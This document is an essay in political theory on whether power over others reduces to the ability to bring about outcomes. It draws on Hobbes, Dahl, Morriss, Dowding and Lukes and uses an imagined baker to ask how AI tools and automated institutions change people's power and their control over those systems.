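# Whether power-over reduces to power-to, and what that implies for judging AI influence

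## Two meanings of power and the question AI raises

In political theory, *power* has two main meanings. *Power-to* is the ability of an agent, meaning any person or organisation that acts, to bring about outcomes. *Power-over* is the power one agent has with respect to another, such as the ability to get the other to do what they otherwise would not. Theorists have argued for about fifty years over whether power-over is a kind of power-to. The argument matters for judging artificial intelligence (AI) because AI may let people do more while they have less say over what happens around them.

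An imaginary baker runs a shop with two employees. A year ago she paid an accountant, kept putting off a website, and gave up on a dispute with a foreign flour supplier because she could not read the contract. Now, with an AI assistant, she does her own accounts, has a website that took an afternoon to build, and writes to the supplier in its own language. Over the same year, her bank began deciding loans with an automated assessment that nobody at the branch can alter, replacing the loan officer she used to argue with. The council sorts licence appeals in much the same way. The company that sells the assistant has twice replaced its underlying model, and since the second change the assistant has refused to draft some of her letters. Nobody asked her about any of these changes, and she has found no one to complain to who could reverse them.

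She is much more powerful than she was a year ago if we count what she can get done, but less powerful in relation to the bank, the council and the company. For example, she can no longer talk the loan officer round. Perhaps she has lost one ability while gaining many others. Or perhaps her influence over him was a fact about her relationship with the bank, and does not belong on a list of her abilities. Much of the dispute about power depends on how we interpret cases like this one.

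The worry behind the example is common. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey report published in October, found that about eight in ten American adults want their government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Many of those adults presumably also like what AI tools let them do.

### Hobbes and Dahl

*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) traces both meanings to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in two books written eleven years apart. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes starts with a person's faculties of body and mind and adds what those faculties can acquire, such as riches and friends. But because one person's power hinders the effects of another's, he counts only "the excesse of the Power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. On this account, the baker gains nothing against her supplier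 if the supplier has bought an equally good assistant, even though both now write better letters.

An excess of power means having more of it than someone else, which is different from being able to make them do something. Two hermits on separate islands can differ greatly in strength without either having power over the other. Hobbes connects the two ideas by assuming that people's powers meet and resist one another, which in politics they usually do.

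In the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness* of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines a person's power as the "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others are instrumental, such as riches and reputation, which people use to acquire still more, so power tends to grow. This definition is nearly the modern idea of power-to, and it doesn't mention a rival. Hobbes does count having servants or friends as power, because both unite the strength of several people, and he holds that the greatest human power is that of a commonwealth, in which most people join their powers by consent. He therefore treats command over a servant as one of the means to obtain a good.

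The same chapter separates a person's power from their *worth*, which Hobbes defines as the price others would pay for the use of that power. An able general is worth a great deal in war and much less in peace, even if the general's abilities stay the same. The gradual disempowerment thesis holds that people could lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over work that institutions now need people to do. This partly resembles Hobbes's distinction, since what a person can do may stay the same while others need it less.

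The standard modern definition of power-over comes from *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the American political scientist Robert Dahl. On his account, A's power over B is the extent to which A "can get" B to act in a way that B otherwise would not. Dahl gives the example of a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where traffic normally goes straight on.

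Dahl turns this into a measure. Let *w* be something A may do and *x* a response B may give. The amount of A's power over B, for that action and that response, is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

In Dahl's main example, a professor wants a student, Jones, to read a certain book over the holidays. If the professor does nothing, Jones has about a one in a hundred chance of reading it. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to about 99 in a hundred, so M, the difference between the two chances, is 0.98. A polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M is zero and the professor has no power to get Jones to read the book by asking politely. M can also be negative. If a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, the father affects what his son does, but not in the way he intended.

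Dahl's measure also applies to the baker. Suppose, with invented figures, that she picks a given payment service seven times in ten when the assistant's maker has set the assistant to list that service first, and two times in ten otherwise. The company's power over that choice is then 0.5. The calculation requires no threat, and no ill will either, because the measure does not depend on what A intends. It also leaves out her new accounting skills.

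Dahl requires that A's action come before B's response and that there be some connection between the two. A full statement of anyone's power also has to give its *base* (the resources A can draw on), its *means* (how A uses them), its *scope* (which of B's responses it covers) and its *amount*. The President's base with respect to a senator includes patronage and the veto, and the means include promising patronage and threatening a veto. Dahl doubts that these components can be reduced to a single figure. A professor can bring ten students to a Friday examination almost without fail, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl argues that any answer to which of them has more power would be arbitrary unless one is ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. Anyone trying to add up "how much power AI has" faces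 the same difficulty.

Dahl also limits the relation to human beings and the bodies they form, such as offices and governments. He does so for convenience and concedes that ordinary usage is broader. He had no reason to ask whether an AI system could be the A in such a statement.

David Baldwin points out in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) that Dahl's concept of power implies nothing about what B prefers and does not require compulsion. It is also not zero-sum, since A's gain need not be B's loss. A person can have power over someone in Dahl's sense and only benefit them. So finding that an AI company has power over its users would not by itself show that it dominates or harms them.

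### Having an ability, using it, and standing in a relation

People keep their abilities while they are not using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares a person who can raise her arm while it hangs at her side to a glass that is fragile before anyone breaks it. Barbara Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, adds that refraining presupposes ability, so someone can decide against cycling to work only if she is able to cycle.

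"Able" can still mean two things, which the encyclopedia's entry on abilities illustrates with a tennis example. A trained player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the *specific* ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from doing so. The same player miles from any court, without a racquet, has only the *general* ability that her training gave her. The baker's new accounting powers are more like what the racquet gives the player than what training gives her. If the assistant is down or its maker has closed her account, the baker loses most of them, however much she has practiced giving it instructions.

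*Possessing* power differs from *exercising* it, because an ability can go unused. The policeman does not lose his power over the drivers during a quiet hour. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, recounts how early critics of Dahl complained that his approach found power only where somebody visibly exercised it, a mistake that later theorists named the exercise fallacy. This criticism applies more to the research than to Dahl's definition. He defined power by what A "can get" B to do, and a statement about what B would do if A acted may be true even if A never acts. But researchers who study recorded decisions will mostly find power that somebody used. Anyone who studies AI could make the same mistake. If a hospital's staff have not overruled its scheduling software in a year, the log does not show whether they kept the power to overrule it and saw no need, or lost that power.

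A *relation* needs at least two parties. Being able to swim is a fact about one person, but being taller than one's brother is a fact about two, and it can stop being true just because the brother grows. Everyone in the debate accepts that power-over is relational in at least this thin sense. The baker's position relative to her bank can therefore worsen even in a year when she gains several skills and loses none.

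A *species* is a kind that falls under a wider kind. Squares are a species of rectangle because every square is a rectangle, with the added condition that its sides are equal. The encyclopedia's entry on abilities treats them as a species of power. It uses "power" for every possibility inherent in a thing or a person, and "abilities" for the powers that belong to agents and concern actions. A glass's fragility is a power in this broad sense but not an ability. Likewise, if power-over is a species of power-to, every case of power-over is a case of being able to bring something about, specifically another person's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives a typical wording, defining power-over as the capacity to impose one's will on others.

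If power-over reduces to power-to, every loss of power-over is also a loss of some ability, and a complete enough list of what people can do would show it. Otherwise, even a complete list could miss the loss. Abizadeh notes that many theorists who start from power-over hold the opposite view, that all social power, including the social kind of power-to, reduces to power-over.

### Human control

Politicians and survey organisations often use "human control" but seldom define it. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, which suited his purpose but would cause problems here. In what follows, "human control" means people's standing ability, alone or together, to set, change and stop what consequential systems do. These systems include AI models and the institutions that run on them, such as the baker's bank.

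"Standing" means that people have the ability whether or not they use it. "Alone or together" matters because hardly anyone controls a large system alone. The baker cannot change the bank's assessment herself, but a legislature she helps elect might, which would give her a small share of control over it.

The definition is close to some recent official language, though narrower. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a proposed international agreement whose leading guardrail is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A system could meet the first of these conditions without the second. It might do what everyone wants for years even though nobody could stop it if that changed, so people would get good results without having control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of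 Control Risk* uses only the second condition, describing loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo unwanted outcomes. But that description concerns an operator and a system that misbehaves, whereas in the baker's case the bank's software may be working exactly as its operator intends and she has still lost her say.

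Defining control as an ability does not necessarily concede that all power is ability. Whether people can stop a system usually depends on their relationship to whoever runs it. The two sides disagree about whether that dependence is just one more condition on the ability or is central to what power is.

### The two camps

Peter Morriss and Keith Dowding defend the *ability view*, that power is an ability to bring about outcomes and power-over is one kind of that ability. Adherents of this view would judge whether AI empowers people by asking what those people can now bring about, including what they can get others to do.

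On the *relational view*, which draws on Steven Lukes, Thomas Wartenberg and Mark Haugaard, power-over is a relation between agents that a list of their abilities does not capture. Adherents would judge whether AI empowers people by asking what relationship those people have with whoever builds, owns and runs the systems, and what that relationship exposes them to.

Theorists do not divide neatly between the two meanings. According to the encyclopedia's entry on feminist perspectives, Lukes argued in 1974 against defining power as power-to, because doing so hides the fact that people exercise power over other people, but by 2005 he had come to treat power-over as derived from a more general capacity. Parietti adds that Lukes still found power-over more interesting to study. One can therefore accept that power-over is a kind of power-to and still think that power-over is what one should study.

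To judge whether the baker, or a whole population in her position, has gained or lost power through AI, an analyst must first choose a conception of power and test whether power-over reduces to power-to. The analyst must then identify whose power is in question (the assistant's, its maker's or the bank's) and what kind of loss people might be suffering. Only then can the analyst tell which measurements are relevant and what verdict they support. The sections below follow this order.

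## Judging power by what an agent can bring about: Morriss and Dowding

The political theorist Peter Morriss set out the ability view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), which he reissued in 2002 with a new introduction. He holds that power is a capacity to bring about outcomes. The political scientist Keith Dowding starts from the same view and adds tools from rational choice theory, which models people as choosing among options according to their preferences. An analyst applying their approach to the baker's case would ask what she can now bring about, what the bank and the assistant's maker can get her to do, and how much of what she gets depends on other people happening to want it too.

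### Capacity, exercise and vehicle

Power differs from both its use and its *vehicle*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny's term for whatever makes that use possible. Alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to make people drunk. Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, uses Kenny's distinction to distinguish two mistakes social scientists make.

The exercise fallacy, which critics had already found in Dahl's approach, led political scientists to equate power with winning. Lukes argues that a record of victories can mislead about where power lies. The vehicle fallacy reduces a power to the resources behind it, such as wealth or weapons. Lukes gives the examples of Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where American military superiority did not amount to power. He still accepts both the use of power and the possession of resources as evidence, since using a power shows that someone has it, and resources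 are a clue to who has it.

Another of Morriss's objections to counting resources is that nobody can tell what a resource is worth without knowing how other people respond to it. Even money works only because others accept it. Pluralists think many groups share power in Western democracies, while elitists think a few people hold most of it. Both agree that citizens have roughly equal votes and very unequal amounts of almost everything else. They disagree about how much votes matter compared with other resources, and more counting cannot settle that, because the answer depends on what politicians respond to.

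Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that judging power by resources is no fallacy as long as one measures them relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on how much of it other people have. Hobbes made a similar point about equal powers cancelling out. An analyst therefore learns little from an inventory of the baker's new tools without knowing what her suppliers, competitors and bank have acquired. Dowding's reply shows that resources can be good evidence of power, but working out what a resource is worth relative to everyone else's takes much the same knowledge as working out what people can do. Anyone who judged AI's effect on power just by counting subscriptions, or the chips a company owns, would still be making the mistake Morriss describes.

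### Ability and ableness

Morriss distinguishes an agent's *abilities*, which cover everything it could bring about if conditions were right, from its *ableness*, which covers only what it can bring about in the conditions that actually hold. This resembles the contrast between the tennis player's general and specific abilities, except that the conditions here include laws and property as well as equipment such as racquets. Morriss cites a scene from Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday* (1975), in which Friday goes home and tells his fellow islanders that the English can live indoors only if they pay someone. The tribe's doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build their own huts. In Morriss's terms, they have the ability to build huts but lack the ableness, because other people own the land.

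The scene also shows how much a person's ableness depends on other people. Pamela Pansardi argues that this dependence makes power-to a social relation. Her criticism applies to both Morriss and Dowding, and it bears on whether power-over reduces to power-to. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss (2012) accepts that people are interdependent but regards this as a fact about human life rather than part of what "power" means.

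The distinction between ability and ableness shows how the loan officer and the baker differ. The loan officer still knows how to judge a small business, but his bank no longer lets him decide, so he has kept the ability and lost the ableness. The baker has the ableness to do her accounts, but little underlying ability without the assistant. If we surveyed people's skills, we would miss his loss, and if we surveyed what people got done this year, we would count her gain without seeing how easily it could disappear.

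Researchers who study voting make a similar distinction. A voter's *a priori* power depends only on the rules, such as how many votes each member has and how large a majority must be. *A posteriori* power also depends on how the other members are likely to vote. Someone who holds one of three votes on a committee has as much a priori power as the other members, but if the other two always vote together, that person never decides the outcome.

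### Why anyone wants to know who has power

Morriss argues that the right way to study power depends on why one is studying it. Lukes could find no author besides Morriss who had asked what the concept is for. According to Lukes, Morriss distinguishes three contexts.

Someone is in the practical context when they have to deal with other agents. Morriss borrows the British political philosopher Brian Barry's observation that the powerful people in a society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. The agency needs to know who could help or harm it, but not whether they deserve their position. The baker is in a practical context when she wants to find someone at the bank who can reverse a decision.

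In the moral context, people ask about power in order to assign responsibility. Morriss thinks the connection between the two is "essentially negative": people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked the power to act. An alibi works this way, and so does the branch manager's explanation that nobody there can change the software's answer, if it is true. Lukes thinks Morriss should go further, because deciding who is powerful already involves deciding whom to hold responsible for significant outcomes, including those that people in strategic positions could have prevented but did not.

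In the evaluative context, an evaluator judges whole societies and may ask how far citizens can meet their own needs and wants, or how far they are free from the power of others. Citizens who do badly on the first count are impotent, and those who do badly on the second are dominated. Morriss insists that these conditions "are not the same and need not be found together". People may be powerless because of how their society works, even if nobody dominates them, and he thinks this is enough to condemn that society's arrangements without blaming anyone.

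Lukes agrees that it would be paranoid to blame all powerlessness on scheming by the powerful, but he doubts that the two questions can be separated so cleanly. Many people in large cities cannot find decent, affordable housing. This problem is structural to the extent that it results from uncoordinated choices by buyers, lenders and developers. But some landlords discriminate, and some politicians could remedy the shortage but do not, and Lukes counts them as powerful for that reason. The disagreement matters less for describing a case than for deciding when to stop investigating it. With Morriss's distinction, an analyst can say that the bank's automated assessment leaves small firms powerless before knowing whether anyone meant it to. Lukes would want the analyst to go on to ask which of the bank's directors could restore the loan officer's discretion.

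### Restating "A has power over B"

The ability view depends on power-over being a kind of ability. Dahl's definition, for example, is about what A *can* get B to do. To say what someone can do is to state an ability, and every ability is an ability to bring something about. So "A has power over B" can be restated as "A is able to bring it about that B does what B would not otherwise have done", where B is part of the outcome rather than the object of A's power.

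Parietti says bluntly that power over others that is not power to do, obtain or prevent something "is not power at all". He credits Morriss with the clearest statement of this point, which Hanna Pitkin had anticipated in 1972, but adds that Morriss backtracked somewhat in the introduction to the second edition of his book.

Parietti objects, however, that the ability view is circular. It defines power as an ability, but its defenders can only define an ability as what someone can do, or has the power to do. He is probably right that nobody learns the concept of power from such a definition. But his objection doesn't refute the restatement, which requires only that "can" and "has the power to" mean the same thing, and Parietti himself relies on that equivalence.

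The restatement also leaves open how broadly to define power-over. A buyer who pays the full asking price for a car gets the dealer to hand it over, which the dealer would not otherwise have done. By Dahl's definition, the buyer has power over the dealer, as a highway robber has power over a traveller. Morriss thinks this stretches the term too far and that we need a richer vocabulary for human dealings. A robber changes what the traveller stands to gain or lose by refusing, whereas an ordinary buyer accepts the dealer's terms. A determined haggler might fall in between.

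### Dowding's outcome power and social power

In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote Dowding's definitions of two kinds of power. *Outcome power* is "the ability of an actor to bring about or help bring about outcomes". *Social power* is the ability to change other actors' incentive structures "deliberately", and so to produce outcomes or help to produce them. An actor's incentive structure consists of the options open to them and what they would gain or lose by choosing each.

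Social power is a subset of outcome power because its definition adds two restrictions, that the actor must work through someone else's incentives and must do so deliberately. Dowding told the interviewer Zan Boag that one way of getting certain things is to get other people to do them. A baker's ability to bake bread is only outcome power, but her ability to get her landlord to mend the roof by threatening to withhold rent is also social power.

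In the same interview, Dowding lists the resources that give people social power. He takes four from the economist John Harsanyi: information, authority, conditional incentives such as threats and offers, and unconditional incentives such as a tax that leads manufacturers to use less salt. He adds reputation. A bullied child who never gives way may get a reputation for stubbornness, and the bully may stop because bullying the child is no longer fun, even though the child is no stronger than before.

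The word "deliberately" makes Dowding's social power narrower than Dahl's power-over. In the payment-service example, the assistant's maker has the same power over the baker's choice by Dahl's measure, whatever the company meant by listing that service first. For Dowding, the company has social power if it can steer her on purpose. If the order was accidental and nobody at the company noticed its effect, nobody was exercising social power over her, although the company might still have it. Dowding told Boag that he has no general definition of power and adopts one to suit the analysis at hand.

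### Getting what you want without power

A list of outcomes that suit someone is not yet a list of what they can bring about. Barry drew this distinction in an essay that asks whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, and Lukes and Haglund set out his definitions. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you do try. Barry defines success as the sum of the two:

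success = luck + decisiveness.

Like Dahl's measure, decisiveness is a difference between two probabilities. But Barry holds that power is more than decisiveness on one occasion, because an actor who could overcome more opposition has more power, whether or not that opposition ever appears. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get the outcomes it wants more often, which makes it luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

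Dowding defines power as "the probability of getting what you want if you act" across all the possible worlds that match the actual one "with the exception of the preferences of all other actors". To test for power, an analyst therefore keeps everything else fixed, including each person's money, legal rights and votes, and asks how the agent would fare if other people wanted something different. On this definition, a change in other people's preferences changes an agent's luck but not their power.

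Suppose three people own the five flats in a building. Anna and Ben own one each, and Carl owns three. Each flat carries one vote, a majority of the votes cast decides, and a tie leaves things as they are. All three owners want a bicycle shed in the yard and vote for it, so it is built. Going by the result alone, they look equally powerful. No single owner's votes made a difference, because the shed would still have been built if that owner had stayed at home.

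We can test Anna's power by keeping the flats and the voting rule fixed and letting Ben and Carl each be for or against the shed, which gives four possible worlds. Anna votes for the shed in all four, but it goes up only in the two where Carl wants it. The same thing happens if she stays at home, so her vote makes no difference, and she got her shed because Carl happened to want one too.

For Carl, we vary Anna's and Ben's preferences. If he votes for the shed, it goes up in all four worlds. If he stays at home, it goes up only in the world where both of the others want it. His vote therefore raises his chance of success from 0.25 to 1, a difference of 0.75. Carl has this power even though he had no occasion to use it in the actual vote.

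The example also shows a problem with Dowding's wording. If the four worlds are equally likely, Anna gets what she wants in half of them "if she acts", so a literal reading gives her a score of 0.5 for a vote that never matters. Barry's subtraction removes this problem, so an analyst who uses Dowding's test should compare acting with not acting in each world and count only the difference.

Dowding's test, which varies other people's preferences, can give a different answer from ableness. Suppose that Ben and Carl also have one flat each and always disagree with each other. As things stand, Anna's vote settles every question, so her ableness is considerable. If we vary Ben's and Carl's preferences, her vote decides the result in only two of the four worlds. Ableness is the better guide to what Anna can do this week, while Dowding's test better shows how much her position depends on Ben and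 Carl continuing to disagree.

This difference matters for human control. Suppose the bank's software approves every loan the baker asks for. She would probably say in a survey that she is satisfied. But if the bank wanted a stricter policy, nothing she could say at the branch would help, whereas a year ago she could sometimes persuade the loan officer. She used to have a little power over the outcome and now has only luck. The same is true of a population served by systems that do what everyone wants but that nobody could stop. An analyst who takes the ability view can therefore detect a loss of control even while people's satisfaction and their other abilities are rising, provided the analyst asks what would happen if the people who run the systems wanted something else.

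### The objection that luck hides power

Dowding extends the idea to whole groups. Farmers in Britain after the Second World War made up about two per cent of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation in the literature was that farming was strategically important, so the government had its own reasons to favour it. Dowding told Boag that this case led him to the notion of *systematic luck*, which a group has when the structure of society means it regularly gets what it wants without acting. He says capitalists in a capitalist economy with competing parties are also systematically lucky. They may be powerful as well, but he thinks that is an empirical question. If someone challenges their interests, they can respond only if they have power as well as luck.

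Groups can also be unlucky in this sense. A large group may fail to get something all its members want because each would rather leave the effort to the others. Dowding warns against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them.

Lukes and Haglund object to nearly all of this. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how investors behave. If investors don't have to intervene, that may be a sign of how much power they have. Lukes and Haglund accept that a single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck, as in a lottery, but not that chance can explain a match that recurs for decades. In their view "luck" explains nothing, and calling it systematic "stretches the notion to breaking-point". They also think that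 appealing to luck obscures the political causes of inequality. Capitalists have less power in Scandinavia than in some other capitalist countries, which Lukes and Haglund attribute to political choices.

They also look for power behind failures of collective action. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law protects them weakly against dismissal and the penalties for companies that break it are mild. In the American South, racist attitudes kept striking white miners from joining with black miners. Someone who concludes only that a group could not organise may have missed the agents who made organising harder. The baker and other small firms might fail to campaign for a right of appeal against automated decisions for the reasons Dowding gives, or because the banks have kept their refusal rates secret. The two cases would look much the same from outside.

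Dowding has a good answer to the complaint about chance. He asks Boag to compare someone who wins $1,000 at odds of ten million to one with someone who wins $1 million at odds of a thousand to one. He thinks most people would call the second winner luckier, though that win was far more probable, so luck cannot just mean improbability. In the 2008 article he adds that luck can be analysed as the convergence or divergence of actors' preferences, and that other features of a society can help to explain why preferences converge. On this account luck is a description that itself needs explaining, so Lukes and Haglund are right that the word explains little by itself, but Dowding's explanation need not depend on it.

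He also agrees with Lukes that power and privilege reproduce themselves. But he wants to separate cases where people act to reproduce their privilege from cases where this happens without anyone intending it, because reformers would have to intervene differently. If the banks are blocking a right of appeal, rules on lobbying might help. If small firms merely cannot organise, they may need an association and someone to run it. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) also defends the idea of systematic luck against Barry, who had come to criticise it. He argues that his own definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and serve empirical research better.

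The investors are a harder case for Dowding, because his own test seems to count against his verdict on them. Suppose that the politicians came to prefer a much higher tax on profits. If investors could make the government back down by moving their money abroad at little cost, they would get what they wanted despite opposition, which is power by both Dowding's definition and Barry's. A government that expects this may never propose the tax, so the investors may never need to act. Many of the people Dowding calls systematically lucky probably have power as well. His test can show this, as long as nobody treats the investors' inactivity as proof that they have none.

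Lukes and Haglund also argue that social power is too narrow. They ask why power must be deliberate, when investors can put people they have never heard of out of work. They ask why it must involve a positive act, when the United States showed its power by declining to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. They also note that a judge has the power to sentence a defendant regardless of what the judge wants, which makes "getting what you want" an awkward definition of the power that goes with an office. Outcome power, which Dowding does not restrict to deliberate changes in incentives, can cover at least the investors and the judge. But if these cases are moved there, social power, the category meant to capture power over people, omits some of its most important cases.

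Another problem is that Dowding's test counts B's agreement with A as luck even when A produced it. If the assistant's maker has spent a year teaching the baker to like its products, her liking them is not luck. An analyst can partly correct for this by asking whether the company could win her over again if she started out disliking them. The analyst would have to consider a fairly long period, because the company would not have time to do this within a single decision.

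Neither side has conceded. In a later reply to Dowding, Lukes says he thinks that what Dowding attributes to luck is probably explained by power, which is often hidden even from those who have it. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the concept of power*, suggests that Lukes could rescue his argument by accepting that he is not using a concept of power. It is safest for an analyst to treat "luck" as a provisional finding. It shows that the agent's own action did not produce the result, but somebody else's power may have.

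### What an analyst would list

An analyst who adopts the ability view would record whose ability it is, which outcome it covers and what conditions it depends on. Part of the record for the baker might look like this.

| Whose ability | Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The baker's | Doing her accounts without an accountant | The assistant works and its maker keeps her account open |
| The baker's | Getting a refused loan reconsidered | Someone at the branch can change the decision, which was true last year but is not now |
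| The assistant's maker's | Getting her to choose a particular payment service | She relies on the order in which the assistant lists them |
| The bank's | Getting her to accept stricter terms | She has no better lender to go to |
| Voters', acting together | Making banks let staff overrule the software | Enough voters organise, and a majority of legislators responds |

The analyst would need to examine the conditions as carefully as the outcomes, asking for each entry whether the conditions hold now, which determines ableness, and whether they would still hold if the other people involved wanted something different. The baker's accounting passes the first check but may fail the second, because the company could close her account. Her ability to get a loan reconsidered fails both.

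Numerical measures of ability must also combine a person's separate abilities, which raises two difficulties. Lukes points out that some abilities matter far more than others, so deciding how much each one counts requires a value judgement. He can move the air by speaking, but a judge who can impose a death sentence has a much more significant power. Morriss adds that someone may not be able to use all their abilities together. A person with enough money for one car can buy any car on the forecourt, but not all of them. Similarly, the baker can now do her accounts, rebuild her website or argue with her flour supplier in an afternoon, but she may still have only one afternoon free.

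## Judging power by how people stand to one another: Lukes, Wartenberg and Haugaard

On the ability view, an analyst lists what each agent can bring about. On the relational view, the analyst starts with two parties and asks how one can affect the other's choices. In the baker's case, the analyst would examine her relationship to the bank, or to the company behind the assistant, before listing what she can do.

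This approach draws mainly on the sociologist Steven Lukes, the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg and the sociologist Mark Haugaard, who do not share a single school of thought. Of the three, only Wartenberg says outright that power-to and power-over are different concepts.

### Lukes's definition of 1974

In the first edition of *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes held that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way that goes against B's interests. Dahl had required only that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, even if B is no worse off for it. Much of Lukes's book is about how to tell whether B is worse off, and he sorts the available answers into three "dimensions" of power, each wider than the last.

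Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of politics in New Haven, takes the one-dimensional view. Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, noted who had proposed or vetoed each alternative, and counted each participant's successes and defeats. Different people prevailed on different issues, so he found no single ruling elite. A researcher who works this way finds power where people openly disagree about a decision and somebody wins.

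The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that some disagreements never reach a decision because somebody keeps them off the agenda. Their two-dimensional view therefore includes *nondecisions*, which stifle a demand before the authorities have to deal with it. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces to stop black residents' demands from becoming politically threatening. Bachrach and Baratz's view still requires a grievance, though the grievance need not have reached the political system.

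Lukes drops that requirement in his own three-dimensional view. A can exercise power over B by getting B to do something unwillingly, but also by shaping what B wants, for example through schooling or control of information. If A does this well enough, B has no grievance. Lukes calls this "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power". People may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative or because they think it natural. There is then a latent conflict between the interests of those who exercise power and what those subject to it would want if they were free to choose.

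All of this could be going on at the baker's bank. If she contests a refusal and loses, a researcher using Dahl's method would record a defeat. If small firms want a right of appeal and the bank quietly keeps the regulator from discussing one, Bachrach and Baratz would find power at work, but that researcher would find nothing. The baker may also have come to see the software's assessment as a fact about her business, like a thermometer reading from her oven, so that it would never occur to her to want an appeal. Only Lukes would look for power here, and he would have to show that the bank or someone else had a part in her belief.

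Dahl's allies had already objected to claims of this kind. Nelson Polsby argued that if researchers may assign "real" interests to people, they can dismiss any disagreement as false consciousness. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people do not behave as a theory of their interests predicts, we cannot tell whether someone exercised power over them or the theory was wrong.

Lukes answers that every claim about the exercise of power depends on what would have happened otherwise. When A and B quarrel openly, the quarrel shows what B would have done if A had not prevailed. When they don't, the analyst needs other evidence and must identify how A kept B from thinking or acting differently. Lukes leaves it to B to identify B's real interests, choosing "under conditions of relative autonomy" and independently of A's power. His example of such conditions is democratic participation. He thinks Matthew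 Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) shows how to begin such an analysis. The book tries to explain why American cities failed to act on dirty air.

In the bank example, an analyst might look for similar towns where a lender has kept its loan officers, and see whether customers there contest refusals. If they do, the bank's arrangements may have produced the baker's silence. If they don't, perhaps she just doesn't mind. This comparison answers Polsby in principle, because the evidence could count against the analyst's claim. But it will be hard to make for an assistant that nearly everyone uses, since there may be nobody left to compare the baker with.

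Lukes also describes a case that Dahl's measure gets wrong, in which two agents each do enough to change what B does. Suppose the bank refuses the baker a loan on the same day that a credit agency marks down her file, and either alone would have made her give up her plan for a second shop. Removing either one would not change her decision, so Dahl's M is zero for both the bank and the agency. Lukes would say that both exercised power over her in what he calls the *operative* sense, although neither exercised it in the *effective* sense of making a difference to the result. Similarly, if each of five employers uses software that would reject a job applicant, no single employer keeps her out of work.

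### What Lukes changed in 2005

In his second edition, Lukes describes his 1974 definition of power as "entirely unsatisfactory in several respects". He had committed the exercise fallacy by defining power through its use. He had covered only power over other people and treated all of it as domination. He had also said little about what interests are, assumed that a person's interests never conflict with each other, and reduced social life to a series of relations between two parties.

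Paternalism shows why Lukes's 1974 definition could not stand. Tanabe (1998), in *Social Power and Education*, gives the example of a mother who makes her sick child take medicine. She obviously has power over the child, but by that definition she exercises none, because she acts in the child's interest. The education theorist Nicholas Burbules, who had adopted Lukes's definition, argued that mother and child have no long-term conflict of interests. Tanabe replies that they still have a short-term one, since the child would rather not taste the medicine. Whether the mother exercises power would then depend on how far ahead we look, which is odd. By 2005, Lukes accepted that someone can be powerful by advancing other people's interests.

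Adapting a definition from John Locke, Lukes defines power in general as the capacity to make, receive or resist change. Power-over is a "sub-concept or version" of this capacity, namely the ability to constrain other people's choices and so secure their compliance. Lukes finds the labels "power to" and "power over" misleading, but he says explicitly that power-over is a sub-species of power-to. He therefore agrees with Morriss and Dowding about how to classify power-over. He disagrees with them about its importance and character: how much of it there is, how far it can work without anyone intending it, and whether people can be subject to it without knowing.

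A good deal of power-over is not domination. Lukes mentions conductors and sports coaches, whose players have to do as they are told for the orchestra or team to work at all. He reserves "domination" for constraints that impede people from living as their "own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he takes from Spinoza. Spinoza says a person can hold power over others by tying them up, disarming them, frightening them, or binding them so closely with a service that they would rather please their benefactor than themselves and follow the benefactor's judgment over their own. He adds that one person may also dupe another. If the baker has found the assistant so helpful that she now lets it decide which supplier to trust, her position is close to that of the person Spinoza describes as bound by a service.

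Some theorists instead define domination as the illegitimate exercise of power. Lukes objects to the political scientist Ian Shapiro's version of this definition, arguing that if legitimacy depends on prevailing beliefs, it leaves out people who approve of the powerful because the powerful taught them to. Lukes's own definition avoids that problem, but he must then say how people would judge without such teaching, which brings back the difficulty Polsby raised.

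He also has to say what an interest is, and in 2005 he sets out several possibilities. A person's interests may be their preferences, including those they have had no chance to express; what anyone needs to live well by their own standards, such as health, shelter and personal security; or whatever makes a life worthwhile. The baker could get what she prefers from the assistant every day while her livelihood comes to depend on a company that could close her account. An analyst who counts security among her interests will find something wrong with this, while one who identifies interests with preferences will not.

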